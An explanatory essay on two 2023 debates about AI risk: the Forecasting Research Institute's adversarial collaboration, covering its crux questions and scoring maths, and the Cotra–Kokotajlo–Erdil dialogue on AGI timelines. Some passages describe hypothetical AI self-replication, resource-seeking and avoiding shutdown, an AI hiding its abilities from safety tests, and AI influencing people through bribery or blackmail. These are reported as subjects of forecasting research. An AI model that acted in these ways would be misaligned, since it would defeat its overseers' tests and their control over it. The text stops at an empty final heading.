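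The last explanation, that the groups had different views of the world in general, best accounts for why talking helped so little. Skeptics tended to treat survival as the normal outcome and catastrophe as the end of a long chain of events. Concerned participants tended to do the reverse. Teshi, a concerned participant, called these styles "default-success" and "default-failure". If an outcome requires five independent events, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. Under the first style that is the chance of catastrophe, and under the second it is the chance of survival. The multiplication is correct in both cases, so the disagreement has to be about which outcome requires the long chain.

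Each side also cited historical examples to support its starting point. Blake cited the Y2K bug and the "population bomb" as disasters that clever people had predicted but that never came. Concerned participants pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

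The groups also differed in how much they trusted multi-step arguments that no experiment had tested. Gus was wary of thought experiments after discussing many of them at college. Blake thought AI risk was hard to debate productively because neither observation nor mathematics could yet check the theories. The concerned group gave untested arguments more weight, and expected AI to change the world too radically for historical averages to help much.

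In hindsight, Rosenberg and colleagues did not find the lack of movement very surprising, because the groups had started from different assumptions and got little new evidence "from mere discussions and reading comments online". This explanation is less gloomy than Kahneman's view that people don't change their minds about anything that matters. People who already know the arguments have no reason to change their forecasts on hearing them again, and three participants did change theirs in response to political news. But the organizers also suggested that views on AI risk may depend less on explicit arguments than on outlooks that people struggle to put into words, or on motives unrelated to evidence.

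FRI's researchers noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails than the concerned participants, which suggested that they might be more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experience. FRI did not measure either trait.

For a future attempt, the organizers suggested a smaller group of participants who work especially well together, support from researchers, in-person meetings, and more background research. They also wanted to try the method on another subject with equally wide disagreement, to find out whether AI is unusual.

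## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: which questions would have changed minds

The two sides' forecasts barely changed over eight weeks of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked the 22 participants to look for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. This produced a ranking of possible cruxes and revealed a large disagreement about how long AI would take to go from doing most mental work to controlling the future.

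### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Besides the 250 or so ideas from participants and staff, FRI considered questions from a sister project in which experts built trees of linked forecasting questions about AI risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Every two weeks, staff picked about 11 promising ideas, quickly turned them into questions and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each. After 33 of these questions, participants spent about an hour on each of four that staff had written more carefully. Three of the four had a deadline in 2030, and the fourth was about economic growth by 2070.

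For each question, participants gave their current probability of catastrophe, the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no. Suppose someone's current forecast is 25%, they think a question has a 20% chance of a yes, and a yes would lower their forecast to 6.2%. The yes case contributes 0.20 × 6.2 = 1.24 points to the 25, so the no case must contribute the other 23.76. The no case has an 80% chance, so their forecast after a no would be 23.76 / 0.80 = 29.7%.

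The two later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one (1.24 + 23.76 = 25), because anyone who expects to become more worried on average should be more worried already. FRI asked participants to revise answers that broke this rule and dropped the six sets, out of 647, that remained inconsistent. It dropped seven more because they implied that a "no" answer would make catastrophe either certain or impossible.

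### How FRI scored the questions

Value of information measures how much a person should expect to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. Let p be the present forecast, c the chance of a yes, y the forecast after a yes and n the forecast after a no. With logarithms to base 10, the formula is:

Value of information = c × D(y, p) + (1 − c) × D(n, p)

D(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

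D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how much a forecaster should expect their score to improve by switching from forecast b to forecast a, if a is right. In the example, D is 0.0536 for the drop to 6.2% and 0.0025 for the rise to 29.7%. The value of information is therefore 0.20 × 0.0536 + 0.80 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127. Most of it comes from the less likely answer, which would move the forecast much further.

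FRI divided such numbers by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts its probability at 25%, that maximum is 0.244, so this crux scores about 5%. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the best one for the median concerned participant scored about the same (5.3%), and the best one for the median skeptic scored 9.5%. The best question varied from person to person, and no single question with that deadline scored nearly as high for a whole group.

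Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But their formula alone gives the first move a lower score (about 0.0002) than the second (about 0.0015). The order reverses when each score is expressed as a share of its maximum, about 5% for the first move and 0.8% for the second. These shares are therefore the fairer way to compare the skeptics, most of whom started near or below 0.1%, with the concerned group.

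Questions with no value are easy to recognize because the answer would not change the forecast. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of the project's data and code, a skeptic called Eve gave catastrophe a 3% chance. Eve thought it 15% likely that AI would play a large part in cyberattacks by 2030 and that a breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. If that happened, Eve's forecast of catastrophe would still be 3%, so the question's value of information was zero.

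Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should be once they know the answer. FRI measured the gap between forecasts a and b as D(a, b) + D(b, a), and then calculated:

Value of discrimination = gap now − [c × gap after a yes + (1 − c) × gap after a no]

The two people should end up closer together if the result is positive and further apart if it is negative. They usually disagree about c as well, so FRI combined their estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds. It did this calculation for all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant and ranked the questions by the median result.

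### The best shared crux

The top question was whether METR, or a project with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models had three dangerous abilities: making workable plans for copying themselves, acquiring resources, and avoiding being shut down outside a controlled environment. Counting its quick and in-depth versions together, this was the best shared crux with a 2030 deadline for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next question was best for only seven.

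The median pair for the in-depth version was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their combined chance of a yes is 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap by 5.35%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. They seem to have applied a percentage from the logarithmic scale to a gap in ordinary points. Weighting the two later gaps directly gives about 21.7, so the expected narrowing is closer to one point.

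Even that point depends on how FRI combined the estimates. By Yael's own figures, Yael's later forecast still averages 22.9%, and Blake's forecast hardly changes whatever happens. The gap shrinks on average only because the combined chance of a yes is lower than Yael's. Yael and Blake should therefore expect to converge only to the extent that Yael expects AI to have these abilities sooner than it will.

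A yes would push this pair further apart. The median skeptic would react to a yes more strongly than Blake, raising their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave that answer only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave a yes a 25% chance, and would lower their forecast from 25% to about 23% after a no. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from years passing without the dangerous abilities appearing.

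A yes would have moved some participants in opposite directions. Ume, from the concerned group, would have dropped from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI clever enough to pass the tests would probably hide its abilities, so one that displayed them was probably safe. Kim, a skeptic, would have gone from 0.02% to 5%, fearing an AI virus that nobody could detect or hunt down.

In December 2026 the deadline is still four years away, so the answer cannot yet be no. A yes requires evidence of all three abilities in the real world or in realistic tests, and depends heavily on what counts as avoiding shutdown. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong asked whether it would be enough for an AI to rent space from several cloud providers and restart any copy that someone turned off, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters.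 The reader thought that breaking in would take a team of human engineers.

Participants had also worried about who would decide the answer. Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to announce that the answer was yes, while Ume doubted that anyone would run such a dangerous test in a sufficiently open environment.

### Popular topics that would have changed little

Several subjects that dominate public arguments about AI were weak cruxes. The last two columns below give the value of information for the median participant as a share of the maximum.

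| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Value: concerned | Value: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| AI alone writes five review articles in good journals and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| US government requires testing before AI is deployed | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |
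| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0% |
| AI-controlled robot assembles a detailed model car | 20% | 5% | 0.46% | 0% |

More than half of each group thought near-term growth had little to do with the danger from AI. Some pointed out that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s, so a return to that rate would not be very surprising. Others couldn't tell whether a boom would be good or bad news, since it might mean either that people could control AI well enough to use it widely or that AI was becoming more capable.

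The groups' estimates of the chance of a government testing requirement were 70 percentage points apart, but this disagreement was not a crux. The median participant on either side would have kept the same risk forecast whatever the government did. The robotics result is more surprising, because skeptics often argued that AI would need capable robots before it could threaten humanity. A single demonstration with a model car may have seemed too small a step.

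Wording could also make an important subject look irrelevant. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI would seek resources and resist shutdown in pursuit of other goals, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this scored zero. Ume thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and Wesley, also from the concerned group, said the answer would depend almost entirely on who was judging.

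### What each side was waiting for

| Event by 2030 | Value: concerned | Value: skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group see a solution to alignment in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar project finds the three dangerous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
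| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether researchers could solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The skeptics wanted evidence of weapons capable of killing everyone or of an AI actually seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues found no overlap between the two lists of top cruxes, apart from each side's interest in its own experts. But they ranked the questions by raw value of information. Ranked by share of the maximum value instead, the METR question was the skeptics' second best, so the two sides had more in common than the organizers suggested.

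Each group's best question was whether people who already agreed with it would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants were treating such a change as a sign of new evidence more than they were deferring to their peers. Gus, a skeptic, argued for ignoring the other side's experts because if their reasoning didn't persuade Gus now, a change in their opinion shouldn't either.

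With only 11 people in each group, many of these rankings could be due to chance. To test this, FRI repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the same participants, sometimes including a person more than once. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top. The skeptics' best question ranked above each rival question in about three-quarters of the draws, but most of the lower rankings were noise.

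The forecasts could also change with more thought. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI, the second much bigger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected such events to raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. In the hour-long version, the figure was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Participants were poor at predicting what would change their minds. The concerned group often expected new policies to make little difference, yet three of its members lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political response to AI.

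### The disagreement about timelines

FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. These forecasts are close, but they give little information about when before 2100 each group expected powerful AI to arrive. Two people can both give 90% even if one expects it in the 2030s and the other in the 2080s.

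The groups' forecasts of economic growth by 2070 suggest that they did expect different things sooner. The question asked whether the world economy would reach a level at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the highest skeptic forecast (11.2%) was below the lowest in the concerned group (15%). For the concerned group, this was the most informative question, worth 8.9% of the maximum. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger and eight thought the opposite, so learning the answer would not necessarily have brought the groups closer to agreement.

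FRI also asked when participants would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

FRI interviewed three skeptics to find out why centuries might separate powerful AI from AI that runs the world. Skeptics' explanations included the following:

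- AI might master 95% of mental work and still need people for important tasks in the remaining 5%, as self-driving cars have struggled with unusual situations.
- Physical skills would probably take longer than mental ones, and AI would need them to gain control of resources.
- AI might run out of useful training data. Two skeptics said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data in the way humans do.
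- Companies and governments might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, against 4% for the concerned group.

Concerned participants expected a much shorter gap. Ume thought developers could reach superhuman AI by cleverly combining existing methods, as long as computing power kept growing. Quentin argued that an AI without robots could act through computer systems or people it bribed or blackmailed. Teshi expected human-level AI to soon far surpass human experts.

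If timelines explain the dispute about risk, the groups should agree more over longer periods, and in one sense they did. FRI asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave these a 35% chance before 2100 and 4% over roughly the next nine centuries. The skeptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the next century and 20% after that. Over the full thousand years, the median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

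The two groups may also have disagreed about what would go wrong, which these totals don't show. For the period before 2100, the medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5% for the concerned group and less than 0.1% for the skeptics, so nearly all the skeptics' concern about that period was about milder outcomes. FRI didn't ask for the same breakdown for later centuries, so it is unclear whether the skeptics expected extinction to come later or hardly expected it at all.

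### An objection to the 2450 date

In a comment on FRI's summary, a reader named Ryan objected that the question about displacing humans combined several issues. It was unclear whether displacement would include people following the advice of AI that faithfully served their interests, gradually turning themselves into artificial minds, or deliberately handing their resources to AI successors. Ryan thought most of these had little to do with how powerful AI was. He suggested asking instead when AI would be as far ahead of present-day humans as they are of field mice, or when civilization would use more than 1% of the sun's energy output.

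The organizers agreed their question was "highly imperfect". They had added it because some participants and early readers wanted to discuss an AI takeover, which had proved hard to define. They still thought a gap of 405 years showed the groups expected very different futures. They also said superintelligence was among the subjects they most wished they had asked about.

Ryan's objection is a serious problem for using 2450 as a timeline. Some skeptics expected AI to remain a tool, and others expected humans and AI to merge gradually. Skeptics in either group could answer "never" while expecting superhuman AI this century. The date therefore combines beliefs about how fast AI will improve with beliefs about who will control it, and the answers don't separate the two.

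### Differences that go beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the dispute to general views of how the world works. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Skeptics tended to think that society adopts new technology slowly and that people respond to danger as it grows. Blake warned against concentrating on technical progress and forgetting the politicians and regulators who would react to it.

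Readers questioned whether the concerned participants' greater trust in long theoretical arguments reflected a difference in worldview. One pointed out that it would only do so if these participants also trusted such arguments on other subjects. If they trusted them only about AI, they might be defending an idea they were attached to. Another thought the difference came from the debate itself, because skeptics can point out that AI has never wiped out a species, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain at length why it will happen.

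The first reader accepted that explanation but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. This reader added that when careful forecasters spend weeks on such an argument and remain unconvinced, its supporters should take that as strong evidence against it. A third reader answered that superforecasters had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several of the concerned participants had records at least as good. To find out whether the two groups really reason differently, the same people would have to make forecasts about a dispute unrelated to AI.

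## The 2023 written dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2023, six months after FRI's participants finished debating risk, the forum LessWrong published a debate on AGI timelines between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. The three had typed messages to each other for three hours, with Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, as moderator. They wrote under their own names, and the full exchange is public.

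Habryka set two questions in advance so that nobody would disagree merely because they had different milestones in mind. The first, from one of Cotra's slide decks, was when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years (roughly 2027), Cotra's was 13 years (roughly 2036) and Erdil's was 40 years (roughly 2063). The second was when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil's median was 2177.

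All three drew a probability curve for each question, though the ends of the curves were very rough. Nobody drew new curves afterwards, so the dialogue shows why they disagreed but not how much the discussion changed their views.

Habryka opened by asking each of them which of their beliefs the other two would most reject. Kokotajlo had a lot to say about Cotra's views and admitted that he didn't yet understand Erdil's very well. The first half of the dialogue was therefore mostly between Cotra and Kokotajlo, and the second half was about why Erdil's date was so much later than theirs.

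### How much computing power it would take

Cotra and Kokotajlo used the same kind of model, which estimates how much compute (computing power, counted in operations) developers would need to train a transformative AI and when they will have that much. It treats better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Cotra had built such a model in a 2020 draft report, and the researcher Tom Davidson later extended it to include AI's contribution to AI research before AGI arrives. Kokotajlo had looked at about half a dozen alternatives in 2020, including polls of AI scientists, the long-run growth of the world economy and the dates implied by stock prices. He still gave them a little weight, but thought the compute models were better.

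His estimate of the compute needed was a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below Cotra's. He explained that he was less enthusiastic than before about using the human brain as a yardstick, and that he doubted the horizon length hypothesis, which holds that AI needs much more compute to learn tasks on which feedback comes slowly. For example, someone balancing a broom on one end gets feedback in less than a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years.

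The hypothesis matters because training compute is the product of three numbers: the compute needed to run the model for one second, the number of training examples, and the seconds of experience in each example. In her report, Cotra had put most of the probability on medium and long examples. Kokotajlo thought developers could train a model on perhaps 100 trillion very short examples and then add 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If a short example lasts one second, both parts come to 100 trillion seconds of experience, so adding the long tasks only doubles the compute needed for the short examples. Making every short example a million seconds long would multiply that compute by a million.

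Cotra surprised Kokotajlo by agreeing with both reasons. She now saw language models trained on short tasks, plus some tinkering, as the default path to transformative AI, and said this change of view had shortened her timelines more than anything else. She thought the better question was how many more steps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 it would take. So before the dialogue began, they already mostly agreed on the issue that Kokotajlo had expected to explain their nine-year difference.

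### Learning from a few examples

Cotra still expected to need bigger models and more tinkering than Kokotajlo did, mainly because AI was bad at in-context learning, which is picking up a new task from what it reads while running, without further training. When GPT-3 came out, people were impressed that it could translate an English sentence into French after seeing a couple of examples. Cotra wasn't, because GPT-3 had already learned both languages in training and the examples only showed it which task to do. GPT-4 could learn the rules of unfamiliar party games, but she still rated its in-context learning well below human level, whereas many of its coding skills were already superhuman.

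A related weakness of language models was transfer, the use of old skills in very different situations. Human brains evolved when people hunted antelope on the savannah, and much the same brains now design rockets and run companies. Cotra saw nothing like that in the models. She compared them to grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon. A model could likewise get an instinct for coding from its training data and be very good at it without being quick to learn anything else.

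Cotra did not think this would prevent transformative AI. Models already contain a lot of knowledge about human work that they would not have to learn on the job, and developers could prompt them to write down lessons from experience and look these up later. But she thought each workaround would take effort and there would be awkward gaps.

Kokotajlo thought the gaps seemed less important when he considered a particular job. Since GPT-4 was already pretty good at coding, he could not believe it would take ten years and another four orders of magnitude of training compute to reach a system that could do a remote OpenAI engineer's job ten times as fast. Cotra thought four orders of magnitude was about right, since it was less than two full GPT generations.

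Cotra and Kokotajlo had a similar exchange about robustness, a model's ability to keep working when it gets strange or hostile inputs. Cotra pointed out that image recognition had seemed good enough for self-driving cars five or ten years earlier, except in rare situations, and that dealing with those had taken bigger models and a lot of extra work. Kokotajlo replied that AI agents can make mistakes as long as they notice and recover from enough of them. Cotra agreed, but doubted that agents would be able to do this within four years.

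By then Kokotajlo felt that the two of them agreed qualitatively but disagreed quantitatively, and Cotra thought this was basically right. She added that doubts about any of these points should lengthen a four-year forecast, because it leaves so little room for an earlier date. Erdil asked why the same was not true of a 20-year forecast. Cotra answered that it might be, but that history has many more examples of big, difficult society-wide changes in 20 years than in four.

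That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that 13 years is the right estimate. Erdil later applied Cotra's argument to her own date.

### The work of making AI useful

For several years, Cotra had been surprised by how few good products companies had built on language models. The products of 2023 were about what she had naively pictured for 2021. She concluded that getting things to work in the real world is slow and painful, and suspected that Kokotajlo sometimes assumed something was only a few years away because he could see how to do it. But she counted him among the few people who had been clearly more right than she was in 2020 about how developers would build transformative AI and how fast the field would move.

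Kokotajlo accepted part of the criticism, conceding that he had been wrong to assume at least one AI company would go straight for the fastest route to AGI. He now thought that tedious practical work and a lack of conviction might hold companies back more than a lack of compute over the next five years. He still expected this to delay AGI by a few years at most.

He also drew a different lesson from the missing products, which he attributed to the time it takes to fix a product's problems and find customers for it, rather than to incapable models. Even if AI research stopped that day, he said, people would get far more economic value from AI by 2030 by building better applications. He expected AI companies to use automated engineers long before the rest of the economy did, because they could skip the polishing that ordinary customers need. He also expected them to have these engineers fix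 most of the remaining problems.

This is the most persuasive of Kokotajlo's replies, because the milestone is defined by what AI would be able to do, not by how many firms have adopted it. Slow sales in 2023 were only indirect evidence about AI's capabilities, but they were still evidence, since one reason customers don't buy a product is that it doesn't work reliably.

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil barely discussed governments. Kokotajlo had assumed that regulation and corporate caution would delay AGI by no more than a year, though he hoped for longer. Cotra expected delay mainly from the growing number of people with a stake in any important technology. Erdil was more concerned about all the causes of delay he might have missed than about specific ones like these.

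### Before or after the cheap growth in compute ends

In 2023, AI companies could still increase the size of their training runs quickly by spending more on chips that existing factories could make. Cotra expected this to last three or four years, until a single run cost tens of billions of dollars. After that, companies would have to wait for new data centers, chip factories and even factories for chip-making machines, so compute would grow more slowly.

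Habryka suggested that this might explain much of the difference between Cotra and Kokotajlo. A forecaster who thinks the first, fast period will be enough expects AGI within a few years, while one who thinks it will fall slightly short must spread the remaining probability over a much longer period. A small disagreement about how much compute AGI needs can therefore lead to a large one about the date.

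Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI able to replace 99% of remote workers would arrive before the fast period ended, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. He said the answer depended on what they had already been discussing, so this was not a separate crux.

Cotra found it hard to argue about the difference between 25% and 50%, which she called "literally one bit of evidence" that one of them had seen and the other hadn't. One bit doubles the odds, and moving from 25% to 50% triples them, from 1:3 to 1:1, so the difference is about 1.6 bits, which is still very little. A single observation three times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong would bring Cotra to 50%. People who have studied a subject for hundreds of hours can easily differ by that much without being able to say why.

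### How much faster AI engineers would make research

Kokotajlo's early date depended heavily on AI speeding up its own development, which he described in three stages. In the first, as in 2023, AI tools made engineers slightly faster. In the second, every researcher would have a team of virtual engineers that worked at ten times human speed but sometimes made silly mistakes. In the third, about a million AI agents would do the research 10 to 100 times faster than people could, while humans watched.

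Habryka questioned how this fitted with a model in which compute matters most. He argued that if most recent progress had come from bigger training runs, extra engineers would help only a little, because they can't get chip factories built in four years. Erdil corrected part of this, saying his best guess was that better algorithms had been doubling what developers could do with a given amount of compute about once a year. He said this looked unimpressive only because compute was growing faster.

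Kokotajlo credited algorithms with about half of all progress and thought that many fairly easy improvements remained. He was working on a team at OpenAI that made models more capable, and he believed the automated engineers he had in mind could make its work go about ten times faster. By this he meant that algorithms would improve ten times faster, while the supply of chips grew as before.

A rough calculation with their figures shows how much depends on that claim. The gap between GPT-4 and the automated engineer is four orders of magnitude, or a little over 13 doublings. If compute stopped growing and algorithms gave one doubling a year, closing it would take about 13 years. At ten doublings a year, closing an equally large gap beyond that engineer would take about 16 months.

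Cotra agreed that many algorithmic improvements remained, but thought that "10x is a lot". Each half-step between GPT models had been hard-won through many small design changes, better ways of splitting training across thousands of chips, and further training to make the model useful. She thought a system that seemed at first to be doing an engineer's job would not speed all of this up tenfold. She expected the tenfold gain, and later a hundredfold one, only after companies had reorganized their work around the new systems and the systems had helped to improve themselves.

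Nobody could check Kokotajlo's strongest evidence, because his job made him reluctant to describe the improvements he expected, and his estimate of a tenfold gain was an insider's impression rather than a measurement. Cotra's doubts also rested on a general sense of how such work goes. They agreed about the direction and eventual size of the effect, and disagreed mainly about how many years it would take to build up.

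### Whether to add years or multiply them

Cotra told Kokotajlo that his whole timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, a joke by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that everything takes longer than people expect, even when they allow for the law. Erdil said he had the same kind of disagreement with Cotra.

Kokotajlo suspected that the three were applying the law differently. He would add about three years to a forecast, whereas Cotra and Erdil seemed to multiply the whole wait by some factor. The reply was that they did multiply, and that this is the right way to lengthen any forecast unless there is a strong reason to treat its subject as special.

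He thought he had such a reason. In his view, Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long plans will take, so it applies to forecasts made by imagining one step after another but not to those that extend a measured trend. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and nobody extending that trend would have halved its slope because things take longer than expected.

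Kokotajlo used this distinction to apply the law selectively. He thought scenarios in which AGI comes soon rely more on imagined steps and those in which it comes late rely more on trends, so he multiplied the time to AGI only in the early ones. He could easily see AGI arriving in 2025, about two years away, and he doubled those two years to get his median of 2027. He might agree to add a few more years, but he found it very implausible that he should add 15.

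Whether the rule is to add three years or to double the wait makes little difference to Kokotajlo, whose two years becomes five or four. Cotra's 13 years becomes 16 or 26. The choice of rule could therefore explain a good part of the gap between Cotra and Erdil, but very little of the gap between Cotra and Kokotajlo, which depends on whether two years was a sensible starting point.

Kokotajlo was right that a straight line on a graph already includes past delays. But forecasters can use the trend in compute only to predict when companies will have a given amount, not how much compute AI needs to do 99% of remote jobs or how much work will remain once companies have it. Kokotajlo had to estimate both partly by imagining the steps, and he had just admitted to falling for the planning fallacy when he predicted how AI companies would behave.

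### Erdil's distrust of extreme conclusions

Erdil thought he differed from the other two mainly in method. He was generally skeptical of arguments with wild conclusions, because people can tell equally compelling stories for and against such conclusions, and he did not trust himself to judge between those stories.

The thousandfold increase in the energy question is about ten doublings, so reaching it in 20 years would require a doubling every two years. Even Erdil's median of 2177 implies a doubling about every 15 years for a century and a half. He didn't rule out enormous growth, but he wanted much more than a good argument before expecting it within two decades.

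Kokotajlo thought the wildness of a conclusion was a poor guide to its truth compared with building models and debating them with people who disagree. Erdil defended his caution by comparing it to gambling. The Kelly formula gives the amount a gambler should stake, based on the odds on offer and the gambler's own estimate of the chance of winning. Sensible gamblers often stake only a fraction of that amount because they may have made a mistake. Staking less has the same effect as moving their estimate part of the way toward the market's. Kokotajlo did not know how to make progress on this crux and suggested returning to the topic of remote work, where it mattered less, and Erdil agreed.

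His caution affected that forecast too. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think something like Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure of the model, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra. If the model was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

This could produce a median of 40 years, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that AGI has an 85% chance of arriving within 40 years if the model is right and a 15% chance if it is wrong. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 50%. Nearly all of Erdil's disagreement with Cotra could then come from the case in which the model is wrong, and arguments about how much compute AGI needs would have little effect on his forecast for that case.

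Cotra thought 50% was too low. In her view, the idea that AI becomes powerful as compute grows should start with a high probability because it covers many possibilities, from agents built on language models to a simulation of evolution. She added that it was almost the only approach that had helped earlier forecasters come close to predicting when AI would start to get interesting. She said that Hans Moravec, who had used it in the 1980s, was "looking super good right now".

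Erdil was not impressed by Moravec's 1988 forecast. As he understood it from second-hand accounts, Moravec had predicted that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If that happened in 2037, close to Cotra's median, it would have taken 49 years instead of the predicted 22. Erdil accepted that more compute makes AI more interesting, but he would expect that even in worlds where compute alone never leads to AGI.

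He also gave an example of how an argument that seems good can contain a hidden mistake. Cotra's 2020 report treated the compute that evolution used to produce human brains as an upper limit on what AGI would need, and this had seemed solid to him. Later he noticed that people can only find themselves on a planet where evolution did produce intelligence, so the compute it took on Earth may be unusually small. When he worked through the details, the correction turned out not to matter, but it could have.

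The example supports some humility, but a forecaster can't learn from it how long a wait to expect. Erdil acknowledged this when Habryka described his position as great uncertainty. He replied that a curve can't simply be "more uncertain", because the forecaster still has to choose a typical timescale. Erdil chose a long one, which he considered suitable for a technology that people think is possible but have no concrete plan to build. Someone who distrusted their own reasoning just as much could have chosen a shorter one.

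### Erdil's median world

Kokotajlo asked for a story in which 2035 passes without AGI even though no war, ban or heavy regulation has slowed AI. Erdil described a median world instead. In it, companies keep scaling for five to ten years, until their largest training runs use between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ operations. They then run into limits on chip supply, and software progress slows too. AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years (it actually took less than two). Image generation becomes more reliable, and coding models handle more complicated tasks.

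Erdil thought that in ten years an individual AI lab might earn about $30 billion a year. AI would be valuable in the way the technology industry was in 2023, and might speed up economic growth a little, but it would not transform the economy. He did not think a training run of 1e30 operations would be enough to make a system that could replace people at most tasks.

This contrasts with what Cotra and Kokotajlo had said about engineers. If GPT-4 took roughly 2e25 operations to train, as outsiders have estimated, then four more orders of magnitude comes to 2e29. Erdil therefore expected companies to reach the scale at which Cotra thought an automated engineer plausible, but not to have built one.

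Cotra asked whether perfect digital copies of a productive human would transform the economy. Erdil said they eventually would, after a delay of a few years and perhaps as long as a decade, because people would not start using them immediately. But he doubted that bigger training runs would produce AI with human abilities, and agreed with Cotra that poor transfer was an important part of the reason. He expected the systems of the 2030s to be excellent at some things and bizarrely bad at others. As an example, he said GPT-4 reportedly could not play tic-tac-toe, even though a full solution to the game may well have been in its training data. Habryka thought the text format might be the cause. Erdil had not tested it himself and called the example anecdotal.

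Kokotajlo asked what would go wrong if a company in 2030 gave such a system an engineer's job. Erdil suggested that it might lose track of a long piece of reasoning, fail to work out why complex code performed badly, or have poor instincts about which research to pursue. He said AI engineers would benefit from AI more than most people, but it would not do everything they did. Kokotajlo replied that existing models had all these faults, that the faults would shrink rapidly over the next few years, and that a system with poor instincts about research could still speed it up a great deal by doing the engineering.

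Erdil had said that AGI would arrive through a "boring process of engineering", with better algorithms and more hardware gradually removing the faults. Kokotajlo asked why that should take another 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300.

Erdil said that 30 more years was only his median, and reminded the others that he gave a one-in-three chance to more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance to more than 175. He could not easily justify a median around 2065, because he was intuitively stating the odds at which he would bet. He did have an argument against 300 years. Hardware and the economy would grow enough in that time to make so much compute available that he found it hard to believe the problem would still be unsolved.

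In Erdil's forecast, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived falls by about a third each time the wait doubles. At that rate, there would be roughly a one-in-seven chance of waiting more than 300 years. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a problem will take years, decades or centuries could reasonably draw such a curve, and this answers Kokotajlo's question better than defending any single date would. But it also means that Erdil's engineering argument had little to do with his forecast. He never explained why fixing the faults he listed should take decades, and those faults were the only part of his case that anyone could expect to observe by 2030.

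Cotra found both Kokotajlo's and Erdil's median scenarios plausible. She gave a 25% chance that events would move at least as fast as in Kokotajlo's and a 15% chance that they would move at least as slowly as in Erdil's.

### What all three endorsed

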